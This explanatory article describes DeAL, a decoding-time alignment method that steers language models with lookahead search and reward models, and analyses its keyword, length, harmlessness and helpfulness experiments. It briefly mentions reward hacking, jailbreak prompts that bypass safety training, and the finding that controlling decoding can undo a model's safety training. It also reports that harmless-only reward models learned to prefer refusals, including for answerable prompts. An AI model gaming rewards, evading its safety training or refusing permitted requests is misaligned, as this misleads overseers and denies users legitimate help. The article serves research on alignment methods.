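# DeAL: aligning language models at decoding time through heuristic-guided search

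## The problem DeAL addresses and the ideas it builds on

DeAL, short for Decoding-time Alignment, is a method for steering a large language model's output during generation without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in February 2024. James Y. Huang was an Amazon intern from the University of Southern California, and his eight co-authors worked at Amazon's AWS AI Labs. Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) published a revised version of the paper in the proceedings of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), held in Vienna that July.

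"Alignment" here means making a model's output fit a chosen objective, which can be as simple as a ten-word limit on a summary or as loosely defined as harmlessness. Developers mostly pursue such objectives through training, but DeAL applies them while the model is generating text. At each step, a search procedure takes several possible next words, generates a short way ahead from each, and scores each continuation against the objective.

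### How probabilities become text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary, which Huang and colleagues put at about 30,000, a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it (Liu, Shi and Sun's 2026 survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Decoding turns these probabilities into text, one token at a time.

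Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. This takes little compute but can miss a more probable text. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.5 and its best successor 0.3, while another opening token has probability 0.4 and its best successor 0.9. Greedy decoding takes the first and produces a two-token text with probability 0.15, though the other path has probability 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping k partial texts at each step. It extends each of them by every possible token and keeps the k results with the highest total log probability. With k = 2, it finds the better path in the example. Sampling instead draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt usually give different responses. Unlikely tokens are usually discarded first. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps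 the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

Probable text is not always useful. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with two models' continuations of "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had received only its initial training on large amounts of text, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an international convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

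### Reward models, RLHF, prompts and best-of-n

It is hard to write down what makes an answer good, and much easier to say which of two answers is better. Reward models rest on that difference. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer; developers then train a model on many such pairs to give any response a single score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, is that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

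P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. As Liu and colleagues point out, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. A reward of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses.

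Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the language model. In the standard pipeline, developers fine-tune the language model on answers that people wrote, train the reward model, and then adjust the language model's weights to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty is meant to limit reward hacking, in which a language model optimised strongly against an imperfect reward model can drift towards wordy or repetitive text that the reward model rates highly but people do not. Users don't need the reward model after training, because its effect is already in the weights. Lambert describes RLHF as only one part of the training that now follows the initial stage, alongside fine-tuning on instructions and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

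An alignment prompt states the desired behaviour directly, so it needs no reward model. Huang and colleagues divide a prompt into the task instruction ("summarize this passage"), the alignment prompt (such as a ten-word limit or an instruction to be responsible) and the input, such as a news article. An alignment prompt takes almost no effort to write, but it works only to the extent that the model follows it.

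Best-of-n applies the reward model after generation rather than during training. The system samples n complete responses, scores each and returns the one with the highest score. This is a form of reranking, which means generating several complete responses and choosing among them by score. Reranking can also use candidates from beam search. Best-of-n does not change the language model's weights. Lambert notes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation to answer. If all n responses are bad, even a perfect reward model can only pick the least bad. Liu and colleagues also warn that if the reward model is flawed, a larger n makes it easier to find a response that scores highly because of the flaw.

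### The case against relying on training alone

Huang and colleagues give four reasons for not leaving alignment to training, and they are not equally convincing.

The first problem DeAL raises is that people want different things from a model, and what they want changes over time, but a developer who fine-tunes a model fixes one set of principles for everybody. Lambert partly supports this from within the RLHF literature, noting that human preferences drift and that a reward model reduces many dimensions of judgement to one number. But the second criticism applies to any reward model, including one used at decoding time. DeAL changes who picks the reward and how easily they can replace it.

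Cost is another reason to align models at decoding time. If training is the only option, every custom objective needs its own fine-tuned model, which somebody has to maintain. Lambert estimates that collecting human preference data well costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. DeAL doesn't remove all of these costs, because a user with an abstract objective still needs a reward model and data to train it on. The saving is clearest when a few lines of code can check the objective, as with a length limit.

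Privacy is another argument for decoding-time alignment. A company might have a reward model trained on confidential data and not want to give it to the developer of a closed language model. Decoding-time alignment lets the company keep the reward model to itself, but only if it has access to the language model's next-token probabilities. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that no provider gave complete access to these at the time. Someone who runs an open-weight model has them but could also fine-tune the model in private. So the argument mostly applies to a provider that exposes the full probabilities but keeps the weights to itself, and no provider did this in 2024.

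The last reason is reliability, since a model may generate text that violates principles it learned in fine-tuning or was given in its prompt. Attackers can jailbreak even the best safety-trained systems by finding prompts that get around the training. This is probably the most important reason for safety, and the only one that needs experiments to settle it. A check during generation can also fail, because DeAL's search covers only tokens to which the language model already assigns fairly high probability, and a learned reward can score those tokens incorrectly.

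Huang and colleagues present DeAL as a method to use together with RLHF, not as an argument against training, and they ran their experiments on instruction-tuned models.

### From A* search to lookahead

Researchers treated text generation as a search problem long before large language models existed. In *An Efficient A\* Search Algorithm for Statistical Machine Translation*, Och, Ueffing and Ney (2001) applied a classical algorithm, A\* (pronounced "A star"), to translation between French and English. Their program kept all its partial translations in a queue. It repeatedly took out the one with the highest score, extended it in every permitted way and put the extensions back, until the highest-scoring translation was complete. The score combined the quality of the partial translation so far with a heuristic, an estimate of how well the program could complete it.

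If the heuristic is never too pessimistic, A* is certain to find the translation that the model scores highest. The heuristic also determines whether the search is practical. On twelve-word sentences, with a limit of one million partial translations, Och and colleagues found that A* finished 12% of the time with no heuristic and 84% with their best one. That heuristic was faster but lacked the strict guarantee, though they never saw it cause an error. Beam search with a narrow beam missed the highest-scoring translation for half of these sentences. A wide beam missed it for only 4% and took 26 seconds per sentence, compared with 394 for A*.

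A translation program can estimate the rest of the score from the source words it still has to cover, but a model writing freely has no such list. *NeuroLogic A*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) instead has the model generate a short continuation from each candidate, called a lookahead, and scores that. The paper mainly addresses text that must contain certain words. Ordinary beam search and sampling do badly at this because they choose each token based on what came before it. In the paper's example, the finished sentence has to include "snow". "Summer" is the more probable next word, but the lookahead shows that "snow" is more likely to appear after "winter", so the search picks "winter".

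For each candidate token the method adds two quantities:

score = log probability of the text so far + estimate from the lookahead

When words are still missing, the estimate rises with the probability that one of them appears in the continuation. Without lookahead or the estimate, the method is plain beam search. It is called "A*esque" because it uses a heuristic as A* does, but it permanently drops weak candidates as beam search does, so it loses the guarantee of finding the best text.

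Lu and colleagues tested it on CommonGen, a benchmark in which the model must write a sensible sentence using a given set of concepts. On GPT-2 without fine-tuning, the lookahead barely raised the average share of concepts included, from 96.7% with the group's earlier decoding method to 97.1%. The overall score from human raters rose more, from 2.50 to 2.70 out of 3. That was also above the 2.60 that the best of the methods tested reached on a GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task. So for this narrow kind of objective, better decoding could replace task-specific training. DeAL explores this possibility for objectives in general.

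### What DeAL adds

Huang and colleagues place DeAL in this line of work and name two extensions. The first is to make the prompt part of the search. The prompt is the state from which the search starts, and the alignment prompt is a setting to tune, like the beam size or lookahead length. A good alignment prompt makes the search easier by moving suitable tokens into the small set of candidates it considers. Huang and colleagues chose their prompts by hand after trying a few. The alignment prompt can be empty when the objective is private or hard to put into words.

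The second extension is a wider range of heuristics. Earlier systems mostly steered towards things a program can verify, such as keywords, logical conditions or a grammar. DeAL accepts these as well as reward models for abstract goals such as harmlessness or helpfulness. RLHF uses the same kind of model as a training target, but DeAL uses it to score candidate paths during the search, adding its weighted score to the log probability of the text. Lookahead is especially important here because half a sentence is often too little to judge for harmlessness.

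The second is the bigger step, because people could already combine a careful prompt with a search. Treating the prompt as a search setting mainly gives a common description to methods that existed separately, though the description is useful. A safety prompt changes only the starting state of the search, and reranking scores each response only once it is complete. Huang and colleagues also describe their search as A*, which is a loose use of the term. In their experiments, the program commits to one token at each step and does not return to a path it has dropped, so it is much closer to the procedure of Lu and colleagues than to the queue of Och and colleagues.

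The 2024 abstract ends by acknowledging that DeAL's generality "makes decoding slower, an optimization we leave for future work". The ACL abstract omits this, along with an earlier claim that DeAL can "address residual gaps in LLMs". Its last sentence describes DeAL as "largely complementary to existing alignment strategies" and stresses how well it pairs with RLHF and prompting. DeAL slows decoding because every candidate token needs its own continuation, and the search discards most of them. In the introduction to the 2024 version, Huang and colleagues called this loss of efficiency inherent to any method whose objectives need lookahead.

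## How the search chooses each token, tested on keywords and length

Huang and colleagues treat writing as a search through possible texts. Each state is a sequence of tokens, and each action adds one token from the vocabulary. The search starts from the prompt and ends when the text is complete. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10^44 ten-token texts, so the search has to skip nearly all of them.

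### One step of the search

To choose the token at position t, the program goes through four operations:

1. It takes the k tokens that the language model finds most probable.
2. It extends each of these candidates by l more tokens, using greedy decoding.
3. It scores each candidate together with its continuation.
4. It keeps the single best token, discards all the continuations and moves to position t + 1.

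The score of a candidate token y_t is

c(y_t) = log P(y_1:t | p) + λ h(y_1:t+l, p)

- p is the prompt, and y_1:t is the text so far with the candidate as its last token.
- log P(y_1:t | p) is the log probability of that text. All candidates share every token except the last, so at any one step only the last token's log probability makes a difference.
- h(y_1:t+l, p) is the heuristic's score for the text including the l lookahead tokens. The prompt is part of the input because some objectives depend on it: nobody can judge whether an answer is helpful without the question.
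- λ is the weight of the heuristic relative to probability.

The lookahead tokens enter the score only through h. Their own probabilities don't count.

*Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads* (2024) describes the general technique in almost the same steps, except that the search picks the candidate whose continuation has the highest reward, regardless of the candidate's probability. DeAL also counts probability, which makes its search more conservative. An unlikely token needs a better heuristic score to be chosen, and when the heuristic scores are tied, DeAL chooses the most probable candidate.

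Without lookahead, even a rule that code can check may give the wrong answer on unfinished text. A sentence that must contain three keywords fails the test until the last one appears, even if it is on track to include them all. The first six words of a summary with a ten-word limit always pass, even if the model is writing a thirty-word sentence. With lookahead, the heuristic is applied to something closer to the finished text, provided that l is large enough to reach the relevant part.

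### A worked example

Suppose a sentence must include "cat", "couch" and "pet", and the model has written "The cat curled up on the couch" so far. The program compares two candidates for the next token. The numbers are invented, and h is 1 if the text and its continuation contain all three keywords and 0 otherwise.

| Candidate | Log probability | "Pet" in continuation? | h | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 2 |
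|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "," | −0.5 | no | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "next" | −1.6 | yes | 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

"Next" wins only if λ exceeds 1.1, the gap between the two log probabilities. The comma has a probability of about 61% and "next" about 20%, a ratio of three to one. With a heuristic of this kind, the search will choose a token that meets the objective over one that doesn't, as long as the other token is less than e^λ times as probable. That factor is about 3 at λ = 1.1 and about 20 at λ = 3. The user has to choose λ, and a value that suits a heuristic running from 0 to 1 won't suit a learned reward model with a different range.

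Discarding the continuation after each step wastes computation, but the program doesn't lose the sentence it has found. Greedy decoding always gives the same continuation from the same text. Once "next" is in place, the model's most probable next token is the one that came first in the chosen continuation, so the same continuation becomes a candidate again, now one token longer. It is chosen again because it has the highest probability of the k candidates and still contains "pet". With an all-or-nothing keyword test, the search in effect departs from greedy decoding until it finds a continuation that passes, then follows that continuation to the end.

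Now suppose that neither continuation contains "pet". An all-or-nothing heuristic gives both candidates h = 0, so the search picks the comma, as greedy decoding would, however large λ is. It can then only continue to the next k candidates, one of which may lead to a continuation that contains "pet". A heuristic that gives partial credit helps when several keywords are missing, because a continuation with two of three keywords scores higher than a continuation with one. The probability-based heuristic of Lu and colleagues can favour one candidate even if none of the continuations contains the missing word.

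### Why this is not quite A*

DeAL's formula has the same form as an A* score, but the search in the experiments meets neither condition for the A* guarantee. It has no queue, so it cannot return to the comma if "next" leads to an awkward sentence. Its heuristic can also be too pessimistic, because DeAL scores each candidate by a single continuation, even though others may be better. In the example, the comma scored 0 because the continuation DeAL checked didn't mention a pet. Yet "The cat curled up on the couch, the most spoiled pet in the street" is a good sentence that starts with the same comma. A search with a queue but the same heuristic could still finish before finding that sentence. DeAL therefore isn't guaranteed to find the best text, or even an acceptable one when one exists.

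IBM's toolkit aisteer360 includes an implementation of DeAL that changes the search further, keeping several partial texts instead of one. By default it generates eight continuations of four tokens each, ranks them by reward, keeps the best four and extends those, for at most ten rounds. The ranking has neither λ nor a log-probability term, so probability affects only which continuations beam search generates.

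Keeping four texts partly protects this version against an early mistake. Its short default lookahead is a weakness for keyword tasks, where the missing word can be twenty words away. The code also returns the highest-scoring text from any round, even if it is incomplete. If the reward is 1 for anything up to ten words, no later text can score higher than a four-token fragment from the first round. A user who wants a short summary therefore has to write a reward that also penalises unfinished sentences.

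### What the program needs from the model

At every step, DeAL needs the k most probable next tokens, their probabilities, and a way to make the model continue from text the program supplies. Whoever hosts the model has all of this, but a customer who only receives finished answers doesn't. Some interfaces offer partial control. Huang and colleagues mention OpenAI's "logit_bias" setting, which lets a user make particular tokens more or less likely, but that setting alone doesn't show which tokens were most probable.

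A search with k = 10 would need only the top ten tokens with their probabilities, rather than the full distribution over the vocabulary. An interface that returned these and let the caller fix the beginning of the answer would be enough. This would be clumsy, since each token of the answer would take many separate requests.

### Keywords

Huang and colleagues first tested DeAL on objectives that a few lines of code can check. They used three open-weight models, all small by later standards: Falcon-7B-instruct and MPT-7B-instruct, with about seven billion parameters each, and Dolly-v2-3B, with about three billion. The figures here come from the 2024 version of their paper.

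The keyword test used CommonGen, the benchmark on which Lu and colleagues had tried their own lookahead. The prompt listed the keywords and told the model to use all of them in one sentence. Since using the keywords was the task itself, the task instruction was also the alignment prompt, and the test compared the prompt alone with the prompt plus DeAL. The search considered ten candidates at each step and looked 32 tokens ahead, which is longer than most of the sentences. The scoring accepted other forms of a word, so "sailed" counted for "sailing".

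The main measure was hard coverage, the share of sentences that contain every keyword:

| Model | Prompt alone | Prompt and DeAL |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B-instruct | 62% | 80% |
| MPT-7B-instruct | 71% | 85% |
| Dolly-v2-3B | 30% | 51% |

Dolly gained the most in percentage points, but DeAL removed only 30% of its failures, compared with nearly half of Falcon's and MPT's. One would expect this from a search that chooses among candidates the model generates, because a weak model leaves more room for improvement but also generates worse candidates.

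Huang and colleagues' examples show both effects. Given "cat", "couch" and "pet", Falcon on its own wrote about a cat purring on a couch and left out "pet". With DeAL it wrote a sentence in which the cat felt "loved and cared for by the pet owner". The two sentences differ from the first word, but "pet" is the twenty-third word of the second one, so a search that looked only four tokens ahead would have had no basis for preferring that opening. The second sentence is also not very natural, but hard coverage doesn't measure that. It checks whether the word is present, so "pet owner" counts as including "pet".

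Dolly had to use the keywords "field", "look" and "stand". Without DeAL, it produced "The field is beautiful today", which includes one of the three. With DeAL, it produced "A field full of flowers looks beautiful", which includes two. The second sentence scores higher on soft coverage, the average share of keywords included, but not on hard coverage, which requires all of them. An all-or-nothing heuristic would score both sentences 0, giving the search no basis for choosing the better one.

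### Summaries of ten words

The length test used 176 articles from XSum, a collection of BBC news stories with one-sentence summaries. The models had to summarise each article in one sentence of at most ten words, and the heuristic counted words by splitting the text at spaces. This time the search considered only five candidates at each step.

When the prompt stated the ten-word limit, Falcon's output met it for 16% of the articles and MPT's for 3%. Adding DeAL raised these shares to 73% and 53%. With 176 articles, the standard error of each share is below four percentage points, so gains of 57 and 50 points are too large to be due to chance. The gains were much larger than on the keyword task, mainly because the models started so low. DeAL would help less with a model that already met the limit.

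For a rule that code can check, sampling several answers and keeping one that passes might achieve some of the same gain without a search at every token. If every sample had an independent 16% chance of being short enough, ten samples from Falcon would include at least one acceptable summary 83% of the time, compared with DeAL's 73%. The same calculation for MPT gives only 26%, about half of DeAL's rate. Both estimates are probably too high, because some articles are harder to shorten than others and so real samples aren't independent. Still, token-by-token search seems most useful when the model almost never produces an acceptable answer by itself.

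In one printed example, the article is about a man whom a lifeboat crew pulled from the sea. With the length instruction alone, Falcon wrote a 19-word summary. With DeAL but no length instruction, it wrote 15 words, which was still over the limit. With both, it wrote eight words: "Dead man pulled from water by RNLI's Lifeboat". The compression changed the story slightly, because in the article doctors pronounced the man dead later, in hospital.

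### What the search cannot find

Removing the length instruction lowered summary quality more than this example suggests. Huang and colleagues had people and ChatGPT-3.5 rate summaries for faithfulness to the article, relevance and coherence. All of these ratings fell when DeAL enforced the limit without the instruction in the prompt. Faithfulness fell most, dropping from 0.79 to 0.48 for Falcon.

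This happens because the models tend to write long summaries unless the prompt asks for a short one, so the five most probable tokens at each step mostly lead to long sentences. If one of the five leads to an early stop, the heuristic raises its score, even when the result is a poor summary. The good short summaries begin with tokens outside the top five, or need a continuation that greedy lookahead doesn't produce. A larger λ would make this worse by pushing the search harder towards whatever short text is available.

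Falcon's summaries of an article about the poet Rob Donn show the result. Donn was born in 1714, and a museum was planning a wall hanging about his life. With DeAL and no length instruction, Falcon wrote "1714-died poet's work to be recreated in Strathnaver". This summary is eight words long, within the limit, but it gives Donn's birth year as the year he died and omits the wall hanging. With the instruction restored, the same search produced "Wall hanging to celebrate Rob Donn's life and work". Both summaries get the maximum score from the length heuristic. The second is better because the instruction in the prompt made short, sensible summaries available to the search.

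In the paper's impact statement, Huang and colleagues argue more broadly that a large enough beam and lookahead can force a model "to behave in any desired way", though this takes more time and computation. If the program considered the whole vocabulary at every step, it could reach any possible text. But it would still have to identify the right path using only one greedy continuation per token, with far more bad paths to choose from. With five candidates, the results depended heavily on the prompt.

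Even together, the prompt and the search help only with the properties someone has chosen to check. MPT was asked to summarise an article about Richard Blake-Smith, who won a race while carrying "his partner Anna". With both the instruction and DeAL, it wrote "UK married couple wins world's most unusual race". This eight-word summary gets a perfect score for length, but the article doesn't call the couple married and points out that competitors don't need to be.

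## Harmlessness and helpfulness as learned rewards, compared with reranking and RLHF

For harmlessness and helpfulness, Huang and colleagues kept the same search but used a reward model's score as the heuristic h, because a few lines of code can't check these qualities the way they can count the words in a summary.

### Three reward models from one dataset

Huang and colleagues trained three reward models by fine-tuning OPT-125M, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters. MPT-7B-instruct, which generated most of the answers in these tests, has more than fifty times as many. Using a small reward model keeps the search's computation manageable, because the program calls it for every candidate at every step, but a small model scores more answers incorrectly than a large one would.

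The training data came from HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences that Anthropic collected in two parts, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). For the helpful part, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help with tasks such as writing or planning and picked the better of two replies at each turn. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. These conversations therefore get worse as they go on, which explores bad behaviour thoroughly but is "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior".

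Of the three models, the harmless reward learned only from the harmless part of the data, the helpful reward only from the helpful part, and the joint reward from all of it.

Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly for either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, measured this on models from two small families, SmolLM2 and GPT-2, which they trained on the same parts of HH-RLHF. Their harmless-only models had mostly learned to prefer refusals. On XSTest, which tests for excessive caution, these models ranked the replies correctly 99% of the time when the right response was to refuse, but only 6% of the time when it was to answer.

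### Human ratings of MPT-7B's answers

Human annotators judged answers to prompts chosen at random from HarmfulQ and from HH-RLHF's separate test sets for harmlessness and helpfulness. HarmfulQ contains only malicious questions, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The HH-RLHF harmlessness set is harder because it mixes the two objectives. Some of its prompts are conversations in which the assistant has already said something offensive and must reply again.

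The scores are the share of answers that annotators judged harmless on the first two sets and helpful on the third:

| Method | HarmfulQ, harmless | HH-RLHF, harmless | HH-RLHF, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Safety prompt | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Beam search, harmless reranking | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Beam search, helpful reranking | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| DeAL, harmless reward | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
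| DeAL, helpful reward | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| DeAL, joint reward | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The safety prompt comes from the developers of Llama 2 and tells the model to be a friendly and responsible assistant. It nearly doubled the helpfulness score. DeAL with the joint reward still beat the safety prompt on all three sets, by 37, 24 and 7 percentage points.

How much these leads mean depends on how many answers the annotators judged. The 2024 version of the paper doesn't give that number, but the scores suggest 30 per set. Of the 45 distinct results it reports across all the tests with learned rewards, 43 equal a multiple of 1/30 rounded to two decimals. Only about three in ten two-decimal numbers between 0 and 1 have this property. The exceptions, 0.34 and 0.48, match 10 and 14 answers out of 29, which could mean that one answer had no rating. The figure of 30 is an inference, but the pattern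 is hard to explain otherwise.

With 30 answers per set, DeAL beat the safety prompt by 11, 7 and 2 answers. Two equally good methods would produce a gap that large as 11 about three times in ten thousand, so the improvement on HarmfulQ is almost certainly real. The gap of 7 is less than two standard errors and might be chance. The gap of 2 is no evidence that DeAL made the model more helpful than the prompt did. The 95% interval around a score of 0.67 is about 0.49 to 0.81, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as 0.89.

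Two papers on training methods from the same period used larger samples. *RLCD* (2023) collected human judgements on 200 examples for each pair of methods it compared and randomised which output came first. *Negating Negatives* (2024) used 200 random questions and two annotators, who had to pass a quiz and didn't know which system had written each answer. With 200 answers, the interval around 0.67 would shrink to about 0.60 to 0.73. Huang and colleagues don't report how many annotators they had, whether the annotators knew which method they were judging, or how often they agreed.

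Annotators often disagree on judgements of this kind. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), which trains separate models for helpfulness and safety, crowdworkers agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when a single label had to cover both. Annotators who disagree this often would give somewhat different scores to the same 30 answers.

### Why reranking did so little

Reranking MPT's answers by the harmless reward gave a score of 0.40 on HarmfulQ, one answer below the base model, while DeAL scored 1.00 with the same reward. Huang and colleagues say DeAL did better because it can turn away from a bad answer in the first few words, before reranking would have anything to score.

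In a harmless example from the paper, a user who asked about oily skin says they will try the products the assistant suggested. The base model replies by recommending a face wash and a moisturiser, and the reward model gave this reply the highest helpfulness score. Reranking by the helpful reward returned "Good luck!", so the beam search probably never produced the face wash reply. DeAL with the joint reward did produce it. It is debatable whether this reply is better, since the user had already accepted the advice and the assistant had already suggested the same kind of face wash.

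Reranking reached a helpfulness score of 0.57 with the helpful reward and 0.53 with the harmless reward, although the harmless reward made MPT much less helpful when DeAL used it. If the rewards had caused the improvement over the base model, the two scores should have moved in different directions. Beam search itself may have produced better answers than the base model's usual decoding. The comparison doesn't include a test of beam search without reranking, which would have settled this.

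Beam search also gives a reranker little to choose from, because its final candidates often share most of their words, while independent samples vary more. The base model gave harmless answers to 43% of the HarmfulQ questions, so a handful of samples would often have included a harmless answer for the reward model to select. DeAL clearly beat reranking of beam search candidates on HarmfulQ, but Huang and colleagues did not compare it with best-of-n sampling at equal compute.

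### The price of a single objective

DeAL with the harmless reward gave a harmless answer to every HarmfulQ question, but only 23% of its answers on the helpful set were helpful, compared with the base model's 33%. With the helpful reward, 77% of its answers on the helpful set were helpful, the highest share in the table, but only 20% of its HarmfulQ answers were harmless, less than half the base model's score.

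Both results follow from the training data. The harmless reward was trained only on conversations in which somebody was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so little in its training taught it when a full answer is safe. The helpful reward was trained on requests for ordinary assistance, where giving more of what people ask for is nearly always right, so it pushed the model to assist with malicious questions too.

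The harmless reward also scored lower than the joint reward on HH-RLHF's harmless set, at 0.57 compared with 0.67. The difference is only three answers out of 30, so it may be chance. But it could also be a real effect, because a good reply in the middle of an awkward conversation may sometimes have to engage with what the user said.

### Mixing the rewards

A user who wants both qualities can add the separate rewards together:

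h = w_harmless × R_harmless + w_helpful × R_helpful

The weights set the balance, and the user can change them for each application without training anything. Huang and colleagues tried five settings on MPT:

| Harmless weight | Helpful weight | HarmfulQ, harmless | HH-RLHF, harmless | HH-RLHF, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
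| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.77 |

The weights in the fourth row add up to 0.75. This may be a misprint, because the paper's examples use 0.25 and 0.75.

Helpfulness rises with each row from top to bottom, while harmlessness on HarmfulQ never rises. Neighbouring rows often differ by only a few answers, but the overall trend is so consistent that it is very unlikely to be chance. The weights therefore control the trade-off, which supports DeAL's claim that users can choose their own at decoding time.

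Weighting the two rewards gives a poor trade-off, though. At a helpfulness of 0.67, the weighted mix was harmless on only 43% of HarmfulQ, while the joint reward was harmless on 100%. Huang and colleagues describe the joint reward as one choice of balance among many, but none of the five weightings they tested matched it on both measures.

A little algebra suggests why. Suppose the search has to choose between an answer and a refusal. Let a be the amount by which the helpful reward prefers the answer, and b the amount by which the harmless reward prefers the refusal. If the weights add up to 1 and the two texts are equally probable, the mix prefers the refusal when

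w_harmless > a / (a + b)

For a malicious question with a = 1 and b = 3, the threshold is 0.25. For an ordinary question with a = 3 and b = 1, it is 0.75. Any weight between these values produces a refusal for the malicious question and an answer for the ordinary one. But if the harmless reward prefers refusals just as strongly for ordinary questions, the thresholds move closer together. If a = b = 3 for both questions, both thresholds are 0.5, and no weight produces a refusal for one and an answer for the other.

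In the paper's examples, the harmlessness weight needed to stop the model from helping with a malicious question varies between questions. Half the total weight was enough for one question, but two others needed three quarters. A user who sets a single weight for all questions has to set it high enough for the question that needs the most, and accept unhelpful answers to others. As with λ, suitable weights also depend on how widely each reward model's scores are spread.

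A joint reward model can avoid the problem because it is trained on both kinds of conversation and can score a refusal differently depending on the question. Bai and colleagues found that models trained on the mixture learned to favour helpful replies where appropriate and polite refusals of harmful requests. They also found that larger reward models handled both objectives better and were less sensitive to the ratio of the two kinds of data.

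Combining the objectives is hardest for small models such as OPT-125M. Tanwar and Atanasova found that their mixed models correctly ranked, on average, 62% of the harmlessness items and 57% of the helpfulness items that at least one single-objective model had ranked correctly. The figure was 87% for refusing offensive requests but only 43% for refusing dangerous ones. A perfect score on 30 HarmfulQ questions is therefore weak evidence that a small joint reward is reliable on other kinds of malicious request.

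Tanwar and Atanasova also found that the mixed models' scores lay closer to zero, even when the models ranked the replies correctly. This matters more for DeAL than for reranking, because DeAL adds the scores to a log probability, while reranking uses only their order. When the differences between scores shrink, the log probability has more influence on DeAL's choices, so a user who switches to a joint reward may need to raise λ.

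### The comparison with RLHF

Huang and colleagues used the same joint reward to train a language model with RLHF and to steer one with DeAL. Keeping the reward fixed is a good way to isolate the question of when to apply it. They used Dolly-v2-3B instead of MPT because their computing resources were limited. They also left out HH-RLHF's harmless set because its mixture of objectives makes the scores hard to interpret.

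| Method | HarmfulQ, harmless | HH-RLHF, helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Neither RLHF nor DeAL | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| DeAL, harmless reward | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| DeAL, helpful reward | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| RLHF, joint reward | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| DeAL, joint reward | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| RLHF and DeAL, joint reward | 0.93 | 0.70 |

DeAL and RLHF both made Dolly far less harmful. Huang and colleagues write that DeAL did slightly better than RLHF on HarmfulQ (0.83 against 0.80), but if there were 30 answers, the difference is a single answer. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take more than 2,000 answers per method. RLHF's lead in helpfulness is larger, at five answers, though this could also be chance. The results give no reason to prefer DeAL to RLHF when a developer can train the model and already knows the objective.

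The paper states that combining DeAL with RLHF outperforms every other method on both sets. On helpfulness, however, the combination only ties with RLHF alone and with DeAL using the helpful reward, all at 0.70. On HarmfulQ it gave four more harmless answers than RLHF alone, which is encouraging, but chance could easily produce a difference that small.

DeAL could plausibly add a second layer of protection to RLHF, which Huang and colleagues compare to the security principle of defence in depth. In this experiment, however, both layers relied on the same reward model. If that model gives a harmful answer a high score, RLHF makes the answer more probable and DeAL then selects for it. Separate reward models trained on different data would protect better against such errors, because they would be less likely to share them.

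The harmless reward raised MPT's score on HarmfulQ to 1.00 but Dolly's only to 0.83. As on the keyword task, Dolly's weaker candidates seem to have limited the search. Dolly's unaided helpfulness score was higher than MPT's (0.43 against 0.33), although Huang and colleagues chose MPT for most of these tests because it wrote better text. This difference is probably noise, and it is as large as several of the differences between methods.

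Both language models date from 2023, and neither had RLHF before these experiments. They gave harmful answers to more than half of a set of openly malicious questions, which left a lot of room for improvement. The scores help compare methods on those models, but they don't predict how much DeAL would improve a current model with extensive safety training.

### Adversarial prompts and control over decoding

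When HarmfulQ questions included adversarial text meant to bypass safety instructions, 73% of MPT's answers were harmless using DeAL with the harmless reward, compared with 20% using the safety prompt. Annotators in this test counted an answer as harmful only if it contained directly harmful information, so the 73% is not comparable with the 100% on the ordinary questions. Huang and colleagues call the test preliminary and the attack weak.

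The DeAL paper also warns that anyone who controls a model's decoding can undo its safety training, and reports doing so in all four examples tried.

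## What lookahead costs and how other decoding-time methods compare

DeAL discards most of the text it generates during search. With k candidates and a lookahead of l tokens, the language model generates up to k × l tokens to choose each output token. Huang and colleagues used ten candidates and a 32-token lookahead on the keyword task, so the model generates up to 320 tokens per output token, or 6,400 for a 20-token sentence. Best-of-n would generate the same amount with n = 320. On the length task, which used five candidates, the equivalent is n = 160.

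These are upper limits, because a continuation stops when the model ends the sentence. If every continuation ended at the twentieth token, the total would fall to 1,900 tokens, or n = 95. Stopping early saves much less in long answers. In a 500-token reply, continuations would run the full 32 tokens at nearly every step, so the search would generate close to 320 times as much text as greedy decoding.

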